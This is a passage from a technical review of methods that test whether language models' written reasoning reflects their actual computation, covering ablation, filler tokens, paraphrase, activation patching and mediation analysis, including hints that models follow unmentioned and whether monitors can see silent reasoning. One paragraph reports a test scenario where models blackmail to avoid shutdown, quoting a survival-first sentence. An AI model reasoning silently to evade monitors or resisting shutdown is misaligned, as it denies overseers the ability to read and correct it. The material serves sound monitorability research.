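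The models may still have needed their written reasoning, because they wrote more of it after an edit. An inserted wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9–32% in eight of the nine models. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 53–167% in seven models and by over 600% in the other two. The models often wrote something like "wait" soon after the edit and then reworked the problem in writing. An unchanged final answer can therefore come from either extra written reasoning or silent reasoning, so a tester should always report how much the model wrote after the edit. The recovery rates are also biased upward, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had already solved.

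The paraphrase did the most consistent harm, although it preserved the meaning. It cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from 15% to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the paraphrase covered only the first tenth of the chain, four out of five models cut their reasoning by about 60%. By Lanham and colleagues' logic, a loss of accuracy after paraphrasing would suggest a hidden code. Here the change of tone is enough to explain the loss, so anyone looking for a code should first check that the paraphrase keeps the expressions of doubt.

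How often a model follows a corrupted step depends heavily on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a wrong step into correct reasoning chains from Gemma-2-9B, a small model, and had the model continue from there. The error reached the final answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error varied between these sets, so they also compared tasks using the same kind. Altered numbers still reached the final answer in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on school mathematics. This fits the argument that hard tasks need written reasoning, although a model may also follow a wrong step on a hard task because it fails to detect the error.

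When the model did reach the right answer, Jia and Mu asked a second model to judge whether the first had corrected the error in writing or silently passed over it. The share of cases judged silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the judge's instructions. A cleaner method is to prevent the model from writing a correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this in one condition by closing the reasoning block straight after the injected error, so any recovery has to happen without further reasoning text.

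### Which sentences matter

A long chain can contain a few sentences that decide the answer and many that change nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score every step by slightly changing its numbers and then forcing an answer. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If $p(s)$ is the probability of the model's original answer after step $s$, and $s'$ is the altered step, the score is

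$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|p_{\text{intact}}(s) - p_{\text{intact}}(s')| + |p_{\text{altered}}(s) - p_{\text{altered}}(s')|\big)$$

The second term of the True-Thinking Score (TTS) captures the contribution of redundant steps. Suppose a model double-checks a result it has already worked out. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. With the earlier steps altered, altering the check lowers it from 0.70 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, $(0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255$, so the check counts as contributing to the reasoning, although it would look useless on the first comparison alone.

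Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard mathematics set, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, all open-weight models. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly destroyed it. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened chains. Its reasoning on the mathematics set shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

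"Decorative" is probably too strong a word for many of these steps, because a forced answer shows only what a sentence has achieved by the time the model writes it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, explain the problem. A sentence that proposes a plan may determine everything that follows, but if someone demands the answer right after it, the model hasn't carried out the plan yet and the answer hardly moves. Their alternative is to resample:

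1. Keep the chain up to the sentence in question and let the model write on from there 100 times, which gives 100 alternatives to that sentence, each with its own continuation and answer.
2. Discard the runs in which the alternative means much the same as the original.
3. Let the model continue another 100 times with the original sentence in place.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$, where $P$ is the distribution without the sentence and $Q$ the distribution with it. The divergence is zero if the two are identical.

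If a question has two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the divergence is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)$, or about 0.38.

Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Forced answers ranked calculations as the most important sentences, while resampling ranked plans and changes of direction highest. Calculations score low under resampling because the model writes the same calculation again, so a low score doesn't show that the model can do without them.

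Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a related measure in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They define the potential of a partial chain of thought as the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there, and estimate it from 128 continuations. A long multiplication that the model always gets right does not change the potential, even though the model still has to do it.

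In correct solutions to AIME problems by six models, the potential rose more or less throughout in only 15–45% of the chains, depending on the model. Between 36% and 62% had a sharp rise where the model completed a difficult step, and 5–41% had a sharp fall, often because the model had started on a wrong approach. In 20% of the chains from the smallest non-reasoning model, the potential stayed near zero until the end, usually because the model had guessed the answer. The reasoning in those chains contributed nothing, but the model would still get credit for it if only final answers were scored.

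Bachmann and colleagues also gave weak models the opening of a stronger model's chain of thought. As little as the first 20% let them solve problems they had previously failed. Even the tiny Qwen3-0.6B did much better with partial reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a different developer. Because this text helps an unrelated model, it must carry usable content and can't be a private code that works only for the model that wrote it.

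Another difficulty with deletion is that the model may write the missing idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) counts how many rounds of resampling it takes before an idea stops reappearing, and measures the effect only in runs where it does stop. In a test scenario where models often resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds, and losing them had almost no effect on the decision (a divergence of about 0.001–0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect, though a reader would probably find the sentences about survival more alarming.

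### What filler can separate

All of these edits change the content of the text, and many also change its length. Replacing the text with filler, such as dots, removes the content but keeps the number of tokens about the same. Suppose the invented model, which solves 90 of 100 problems with written reasoning and 36 without, solves 42 when given one dot for each word it would have written. Filler has then recovered 6 of the 54 lost points, or 11%. The other 48 depend on the content of the text, or at least on something that dots don't supply.

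In Greenblatt's experiments on the competition problems, counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score without reasoning from 45% to 51%. With reasoning, the model scored 91%, so the filler recovered 6 of the 46 points lost without reasoning, or 13%. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well.

Earlier models couldn't use filler this way. Lanham and colleagues saw no gain from it in 2023, and Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found in 2024 that it helped only after special training, and only on tasks whose parts a model can work on in parallel. Greenblatt's models had no such training, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, and the problems weren't chosen to suit parallel work.

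One reader objected that the filler might help by acting as a cue, not by giving the model extra computation. A prompt that offers "extra space to process the problem" could put the model in a mode where correct answers are more likely. Greenblatt tried different descriptions of the filler on Opus 4.5 and found that the framing made almost no difference. That addresses the wording of the instruction, but the filler itself could still be a cue.

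Baherwani and colleagues have run the largest study of the question. They tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers, on nested arithmetic and on counting the variables in a short program, with 1,000 problems for each task. They tried 17 types of filler, including counting, animal names, US states, digits of pi and the word "pause". The gains, at most about 13 points, varied with the model and the task. With counting as the filler, and ten solved examples in the prompt, some of the results were:

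| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

With 1,000 problems, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about 3 points in either direction, so the small changes are weak evidence of a real effect. Claude Opus 4.6's 30-point jump on arithmetic is also misleading. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies despite instructions not to, and Baherwani and colleagues had to discard those replies, which probably left the easier problems.

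The filler's content affected the results, which shouldn't happen if filler only gives the model more computation. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5 but had no effect on Qwen3-235B. For Qwen3-235B, the fillers that hurt most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. On multiplication, animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's score from 90.6% to nearly zero because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. A tester who tries only one filler could therefore miss a real gain or mistake a formatting failure for a loss of reasoning. But picking the best of 17 fillers and measuring its gain on the same problems exaggerates the gain, so it's better to choose the filler on one set of problems and measure it on another.

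Baherwani and colleagues next asked whether filler helps a model with a second task that leaves no trace in the text. They told the model to multiply as usual but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised Opus 4.5's success on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% without hurting its multiplication on the rest. It brought no significant gain on two harder rules, which were about remainders after dividing by 3 and by 7. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the odd products, but its accuracy on the others fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. The odd-product rule is easier than it sounds, because a product is odd only if both factors are, so the model only has to check two final digits and doesn't need to compute the product. Baherwani and colleagues present the result as evidence of an ability, and don't claim that filler would help a model hide misbehaviour from a monitor.

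To see where the benefit arises, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. On variable counting, animal names used as filler help Qwen3-235B a lot, and Fibonacci numbers help it little. Copying the animal-name activations into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference at every layer tested up to layer 30 of 94. Recovery fell to 54% at layer 50 and below zero from layer 70. Copying at a single position recovered nothing. High recovery is expected in the lowest layers, where copying activations is close to swapping the words themselves. The decline is more informative because it shows that later positions have apparently already received whatever information they use from the filler by layer 70.

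Training didn't strengthen the ability to benefit from filler. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B and let it pick its own filler. On multiplication, it soon settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits. Compared with no filler, this raised the chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right by about 1 percentage point, but it hardly helped single attempts, and no advantage from filler persisted at test time. Training the model on examples with filler failed in every configuration they tried. They tested only one model and a few methods, so their results don't rule out that a developer could succeed.

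The most important caution is that filler can raise accuracy without giving the model useful extra computation on the question. On multiplication without solved examples, counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the filler positions were blocked from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from something else, such as a change in how attention spreads over the prompt. The evidence for Opus 4.5 points the other way. Repeating the word "pause" after the question added 8.9 points on multiplication, but repeating it before the question, where the model couldn't yet use it to work on the problem, added only 1.6. Extra computation on the question may well explain the gain in one model and not in another.

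For the invented model, the 6 recovered points therefore measure the whole effect of the extra tokens, not just the problems solved by silent reasoning in the filler. The model might also do more silent reasoning alongside real sentences than alongside dots, and a filler test can't detect that.

### When the edit changes what it measures

The main flaw of ablation is that the model would usually never have written the edited text. It may repair the text, or stop relying on it and reason silently instead, and either response makes the original text look less important than it was. Strange text can also disrupt a model completely, as the animal names did with Qwen3.5-397B, which makes the missing reasoning look more important than it was.

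Macar and colleagues compared two ways of inserting sentences into a model's reasoning, using scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or expose their secrets. The sentences expressed doubt, ethical concern or another option. The researchers wrote some by hand or took them from other chains of thought, and these changed the rate of blackmail very little. They got the others by resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with the desired meaning at that point. These had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the blackmail. An experiment with only the first kind would have suggested that the written reasoning barely affects the decision.

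In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, it writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed one number, for example the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Over five such steps, the next number followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average, and only 21.1% of the time for the second addition. Such a low rate is usually taken to mean that the model mostly has the answer to this sum already and writes the step without relying on it.

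Kang and colleagues then repeated the edit with the model's attention pattern frozen. This pattern sets how much information each position takes from each earlier one. They recorded it in unedited runs and forced the model to use it on the edited text, and the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. To check that freezing alone wasn't responsible, they also imposed patterns recorded from edited runs, and the rate was 14.7%. So the edit itself shifts attention away from the altered number, and the model gets the right sum in some other way. Without the edit, the model seems to use the written number most of the time.

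Neither figure is the true influence of the written number. Forcing a model to use attention patterns from other problems is an unnatural intervention, and it might make the model read a number that it would otherwise partly ignore. Kang and colleagues also chose sums that a model can do silently, so it doesn't have to rely on the written number, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. Still, two defensible versions of the same test put the influence of one written number at 21% and at 73%, so a report that gives only the first is badly incomplete.

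After editing an error into the model's reasoning, the researchers let it continue and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3%. In 13%, it reasoned with the error but still gave the right answer. In another 10%, it added a step that cancelled the error, such as turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325, which has the same total. These continuations look like sound working, but the model apparently already had the answer and wrote steps that would lead to it.

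Models are poor at reporting that their reasoning has been tampered with. Napa and colleagues altered half of the chains of four large open-weight models and asked the models which ones had been altered. Accuracy was only modestly above chance when the models were warned that someone might have edited the text, and at chance without the warning. Often the models couldn't even tell that the second half of a chain was missing. So the shift that Kang and colleagues found probably doesn't require a model to recognise an edit as an edit, only that a number clashes with the numbers around it. When told that a chain contained one irrelevant extra step, the models found it 42.5–89.5% of the time, but they almost never located a deleted or reworded step. Deletions and rewordings are therefore harder for models to detect than insertions, which is a reason to prefer them, but von Recum and colleagues'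 paraphrases still did harm, so an edit can disturb a model even when it is hard to detect.

### Controls to run

Deleting text also reduces the number of forward passes, so whenever testers delete something, they should add a second condition that fills the gap with the same number of tokens. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in one reply, while a monitor penalised any work on the second question in the reasoning for the first. Deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%. Putting a single random token in the gap restored the accuracy completely, so the drop came from leaving the gap empty, not from losing hidden work on the second question.

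For single sentences, the best replacement is text the model itself produces from the same starting point. Some replacements should keep the original meaning and some should change it. If replacements with the same meaning already shift the answers by 5 points, then most of an 8-point shift from replacements with a different meaning comes from disturbing the text. This method takes a lot of computation. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so at 100 continuations per sentence, testing a chain of that length takes over 14,000 continuations. The method also can't test a sentence that the model would never write, such as a wrong carry in an easy sum. A tester has to insert such sentences by hand, and should then report what the model wrote afterwards and, where the activations are accessible, repeat the test with frozen attention.

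The tester can replace the model's reasoning with a chain that the same model wrote for a different question, trimmed to the same length, and ask for the answer immediately. This keeps the style and length of real reasoning and removes only the relevant content. If the invented model scores about 42, as it did with dots, then the 48-point drop from 90 depends on content about the problem. If it scores 25, below the 36 it gets with no text, the other problem's reasoning is misleading it, and the gap between 90 and 25 overstates what it gains from its own reasoning. The tester can also count how often the model gives the other problem's answer, since this shows directly that it is reading the text.

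In this control, the model shouldn't be allowed to keep writing. Von Recum and colleagues inserted the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic and let the models continue. The models typically followed it for a few sentences and then returned to the original problem. On logic problems, when the insertion came a tenth of the way through the reasoning, adding the word "Wait" after it raised the success rate by 20.5 points, so much of the apparent damage had come from models staying on the new topic.

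## Tracing how much of the effect passes through the text

Editing a model's written reasoning can show that the answer depends on the text, but not how much of the question's effect on the answer passes through the text. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, estimates this by giving the model a question together with reasoning it wrote for a different version of that question.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

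The question can affect the answer along two paths. One goes through the written reasoning. The other goes directly to the answer, because the model can still read the question when it answers. Anything the model works out along the direct path stays silent.

Let $x$ be the original question and $x'$ a version with one thing changed. $M(x)$ is the reasoning the model writes for $x$ (the $M$ stands for mediator), and $Y(x, M(x))$ is the probability that it then gives some chosen answer. A tester can also paste in the reasoning for the other version, so $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the probability of that answer after the original question and the reasoning for the changed one. There are three effects to calculate:

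- The total effect is $Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$, where both the question and the reasoning change.
- The natural direct effect is $Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))$, where the question changes and the reasoning stays as it was.
- The natural indirect effect is $Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$, where the question stays as it was and only the reasoning changes.

"Natural" means that the reasoning is always something the model wrote for one of the two questions, not something the tester made up.

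Take an invented word problem about a delivery van, in which the tester changes 12 parcels to 15 and tracks the answer that is right for 15:

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.02 |
| Old | New | 0.62 |
| New | Old | 0.20 |
| New | New | 0.88 |

The total effect is 0.86, the indirect effect 0.60 and the direct effect 0.18. The remaining 0.08 is interaction, which appears only when the new question and the new reasoning come together. The text's share of the total effect is 0.60/0.86, or 70%, without the interaction and 0.68/0.86, or 79%, with it. Both conventions are legitimate, so testers should state which one they use. In their thyroid test, Bürger and colleagues measured only the direct effect, which was about 7% of the total. This implies that 93% passes through the text if the interaction is included, but the share without the interaction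 can't be calculated from that result.

The choice of scale can matter even more. Many studies measure effects in log-probabilities, where a rise from 0.02 to 0.20 counts for more than one from 0.20 to 0.88, because the first is tenfold and the second only about fourfold. On that scale, the text's share calculated from the same four numbers is 91% under the first convention and 39% under the second.

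A model writes different reasoning each time, so each of the four probabilities should be an average over many chains. The tester should also ask for the answer as soon as the pasted reasoning ends. Otherwise, the model could write a correction and use the text in a way the analysis doesn't count.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

When a hint changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, as often happened in Anthropic's tests, the omission doesn't prove that the hint worked silently. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used mediation analysis to check whether it did. They tested three kinds of hint on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours some answer, an answer given in the question's metadata, and black squares that mark the right option in the solved examples and the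 hinted option in the real question.

In three small models, the reasoning did not mention the hint in roughly 80% or more of the cases where it changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava took $x$ as the question without the hint, $x'$ as the question with it, and $Y$ as the probability of the hinted answer. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every small model on every question set, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Neither effect was consistently larger, with the direct effect larger for Gemma-3-4B on two of the three sets and the indirect effect larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

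The kind of hint made more difference. The metadata hint worked mostly by the direct route and the black squares mostly through the text. A simpler test points the same way. Zaman and Srivastava took cases with an unmentioned hint, replaced the reasoning with three dots, left the hint in place and counted how often the answer changed:

| Model and question set | Metadata hint | Black squares |
|---|---|---|
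| Llama-3.3-70B, StrategyQA | 0 of 188 (0%) | 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 0 of 160 (0%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |
| Qwen3-32B, OpenbookQA | 36 of 146 (25%) | 47 of 65 (72%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC-Easy | 427 of 2,272 (19%) | 34 of 69 (49%) |

This makes sense, because the metadata simply gives the answer away, while the model has to infer what the squares mean.

For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative on both question sets. The reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely when pasted after the question without the hint. In this case, a percentage is not a sensible way to describe how much of the effect passes through the text. For example, if the direct effect were 0.50 and the indirect effect −0.10, with no interaction, the total would be 0.40, making the direct share 125% and the indirect share −25%.

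Written reasoning can carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint, because the hint changes what the model argues. A reader can then see a weak argument without seeing that the hint caused it. One question asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model correctly wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed". With metadata pointing to "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. Another asked whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. The model first argued that the coin would sink or get stuck, but after the professor hint it argued that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along.

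In these examples the reasoning ends by stating an answer, so some of the indirect effect may come from the model copying that last sentence. An experiment by Macar and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They took 40 exam questions on which a hint citing a professor often misled a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each question, they chose a chain that followed the hint without mentioning it and cut it off after each sentence in turn. They put each partial chain after the question, with the hint removed, and had the model continue it 100 times. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they included more sentences, with no single sentence responsible for the increase. The word "wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often in the hinted chains. They call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which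 fact to recall or whether to go back and check.

A large indirect effect therefore doesn't mean that a monitor could detect the influence by reading a single chain. An overseer who already suspects a particular influence can do better by comparing many chains. Macar and colleagues found that changing only the name on a résumé shifted which considerations Qwen3-8B raised, and that these shifts helped explain its biased decisions. Repeated sampling can also produce an explicit mention of the influence. With 16 chains, Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but extra chains hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning the other two kinds of hint.

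One weakness of Zaman and Srivastava's study is that the model used to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found. But when Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test on chains that contained no hint-related words, the results were similar.

### Moving activations instead of text

With an open-weight model, researchers can also replace the activations at the positions of the reasoning tokens without changing the text. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) used this method to compute a score they call the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They run the model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without it. At one layer, they copy activations from the second run into the reasoning positions of the first and record the drop, $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$, in the log-probability of a reference answer.

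Any patch can disturb a model, so they need a control. They patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, average over several draws and call that drop $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Both drops count as zero if the answer becomes more likely. The index at each layer is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

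with safeguards that set it to zero, or shrink it, when both drops are tiny. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.9 and patching random positions lowers it by 0.3, the index is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. Drops of 0.09 and 0.03 also give 0.5, although the effect is ten times smaller. So the index compares reasoning positions with other positions. It is not the share of an effect that passes through the text, and it should come with the two drops.

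Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested 11 models from the Phi, Qwen and DialoGPT families on 20 yes-or-no questions. The index, averaged over layers, was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. They conclude that training for reasoning matters more than size, and that models with an index near zero may be bypassing their written reasoning.

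The evidence for bypassing is weak. The reasoning on these questions consisted of facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, not text the models wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the index was always zero or almost zero, but the "reasoning" was only the sentence "Let's think step by step", so there was no written reasoning to bypass. On 20 school mathematics problems, the index ranged from zero (on five of them) to 0.87. That test used DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model whose baseline probability for the correct answer was below 1% on every problem. The results for two models on the yes-or-no questions are also identical in every column, which is probably a mistake.

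The measured effect can also be zero when the model does use the text. In the early layers, attention may copy what the model needs from the reasoning positions to later positions, and patching the reasoning positions in later layers then has no effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a low value at a given layer means only that the reasoning positions no longer matter from that layer on.

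Another study of Qwen3-4B reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had the model write out its own steps for chains of two to six lookups among invented names. They then changed one fact, ran the model again and copied the activations for the altered step into the original run. They knew which final answer the altered step should produce, so they could test for that answer rather than for any change. The model gave it in 76.9% of cases when they patched layer 8. Patching random positions produced it about 11% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, as one would expect if information from the step had already reached later positions.

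Changing the name in the text produced the predicted answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its written steps. But patching the original fact in the prompt, which they treat as the upper limit for a patch, worked only 83% of the time. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name readable in the layers below, so some of the gap is probably because patches are a weaker intervention than edits.

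### Patches that start the model writing

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, moved activations in the other direction, from a run with reasoning into one without. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% with written reasoning and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. For each problem, they copied the activations at a single reasoning token and layer into the last position of the direct-answer prompt and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token in the reasoning and about half the layers.

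At least one of these patches led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems (99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B), including most of those where the original reasoning had gone wrong. The details support a more modest reading than the title, which suggests that the solution was already present in the activations.

The 99.5% counts a problem as solved if any one of very many attempts succeeds. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches worked, an average of 650 per problem. If each attempt had a 5% chance and the attempts were independent, 100 of them would include at least one success 99.4% of the time. Individual patches succeeded about 20–30% of the time in Llama, depending on the layer. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations in successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked. The content of the activations clearly matters, but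 a disturbance alone is sometimes enough to make a patch work.

The model was free to write after the patch, and it often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. The answer was right 62.5% of the time when a patch led to full written reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it led to a bare answer, which is barely better than without any patch. Many successful patches therefore seem to have restarted written reasoning. That would also explain how a patch could correct an answer the model had first got wrong, since it gave the model another attempt.

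The positions of the best patches fit this explanation. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning worked most often, and those from verbs worked far better than those from the numbers going into a calculation (41.8% against 13.2% in Llama). With a generous output limit, a single location in the first quarter recovered 71–80% of problems, while the best location in any later quarter recovered at most 24%. With fewer than 25 tokens of output, the last quarter did best, but only after a search over at least 50 locations. Early activations may carry a plan or an understanding of the problem, but the model usually still has to write out the steps. A test for silent solutions with this method should therefore allow only a few tokens of output and use different problems from those used to choose the location.

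### Do activations at written tokens count as externalized?

Suppose a model writes "= 13" and its activations at that position also encode that the question looks like a test. Both pieces of information are present at a written token, but only the 13 is externalized, so the information about the test counts as silent.

Such silent information can lower the text's measured share of the effect in a mediation analysis and raise it in an activation patching study. In a mediation analysis, the tester pastes the old reasoning after the new question, and the model recomputes the activations at every reasoning position with the new question in its context. Anything those activations pick up from the new question without changing the words counts towards the direct effect. An activation patch moves the written and silent information together, and the CMI attributes the effect of both to the chain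 of thought.

In Baherwani and colleagues' filler experiment, the activations at the positions of the animal names carried most of the benefit, although the names themselves contained no information about the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that activations can determine whether a model uses a sentence. They averaged the activations of steps that strongly affected the answer and subtracted the average for steps that barely did. Adding this difference to the activations of other steps, without changing the words, could make a model follow an error it had been ignoring, and subtracting it could make the model ignore an error it had been following.

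*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that the same internal features had similar effects on the answer whether the model reasoned in writing or answered directly. Finding that a feature affects the answer during written reasoning therefore doesn't establish how much of the effect passes through the text.

It is reasonable to count reasoning as externalized only if it still affects the answer when the text is copied without its activations. A tester can look for silent content by patching activations between two runs that have identical reasoning text but different questions, such as one with a hint and one without. Because the text is the same in both runs, any change in the answer must come from something a reader couldn't see.

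### Steps that are necessary and steps that are sufficient

Mediation analysis treats a chain of thought as one block. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores single steps, using definitions adapted from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Let $S$ be a chain that leads to the correct answer $y$, and let $S'$ be the same chain with one step replaced by a wrong version and every later step rewritten. Let $\bar{S}$ be other reasoning that failed to reach $y$, and let $A_S$ be the answer the model gives with chain $S$.

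- The probability of necessity is $P(A_{S'} \neq y \mid A_S = y)$: given that the model was right, how likely is it that it would have been wrong without this step?
- The probability of sufficiency is $P(A_S = y \mid A_{\bar{S}} \neq y)$: given that the model was wrong with other reasoning, how likely is it that this chain would have made it right?
- The probability of both is $P(A_S = y,\ A_{S'} \neq y)$.

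Yu and colleagues apply sufficiency to the whole chain and necessity to each step. If the full chain always gives the right answer, the probability that both hold is one minus the chance that the answer is still right after a step is replaced. For example, if 3 of 10 rewritten chains still succeed, the probability is 0.7. In practice, they also have a model judge whether each rewritten chain is coherent, so their scores don't depend only on the answer.

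They then removed every step that scored below a threshold. With Qwen-2.5-72B, this gave:

| Problems | Words | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 114 → 27 | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder) | 282 → 169 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME (competition) | 531 → 523 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

The method prunes only chains that reach the right answer, and only one in six did here, which may be why almost every step looks necessary on the hardest problems. DeepSeek-R1 allows a fairer comparison because it got 79% of the AIME problems right before pruning. Pruning removed 46% of its words on AIME, 74% on MATH-500 and 70% on GSM8K. Its chains still kept more of their text on hard problems, but by a much smaller margin.

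The procedure also uses the correct answer, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that models reason better with less text. Training on the pruned chains is a better test. It shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 from 1,442 words to 912 and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training on the unpruned chains left the length about the same but raised accuracy further, to 81.6%, so some of the text that looked unnecessary may have been useful.

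If two steps contain the same result, each has a necessity of zero, although removing both might ruin the answer. The second term of Zhao and colleagues' score detects such redundant steps. Rewriting the chain for every step also takes a lot of compute. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a causal model of how the parts of a single chain influence later output, and the number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of parts.

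### When the split breaks down

In the parcel example, the new question contains the number 15, while the old reasoning uses 12. The model may rely on the question, rely on the reasoning, or treat the mismatch as an error and recompute the answer silently. The 0.20 in the table may therefore reflect how the model handles contradictions rather than how much it reasons silently when the question and text agree. Edited text that a model would never write causes a similar problem. Mediation analysis works better with hints that the reasoning never mentions, because that reasoning doesn't contradict either version of the question.

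Interaction can also be far larger than 0.08. A model might give the new answer only if the question and the reasoning both support it. If only one does, the probability stays at 0.02, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the entire 0.86 is interaction. The text's share is then 0% under one convention and 100% under the other. Publishing all four probabilities lets readers see this.

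The share also depends on what the tester changed and on the task. The metadata and the black squares gave different splits in the same models, so a result for one kind of influence is weak evidence about another. Differences between tasks can be just as large. In the set of hard reasoning tasks that Jia and Mu used, an inserted error reached the final answer in 16% to 97% of cases, depending on the task, so an average over such a set is weak evidence about any single task in it.

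Most of the models in these studies are small, and even modest differences in size can change the result. On chains of six lookups, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patches produced the predicted answer at least 75% of the time in Qwen3-4B but only 30% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B. The largest model in Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis had 70 billion parameters. Only the developers of the leading commercial models can currently measure the split between written and silent reasoning in those models.

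## Finding when the answer is settled inside the model

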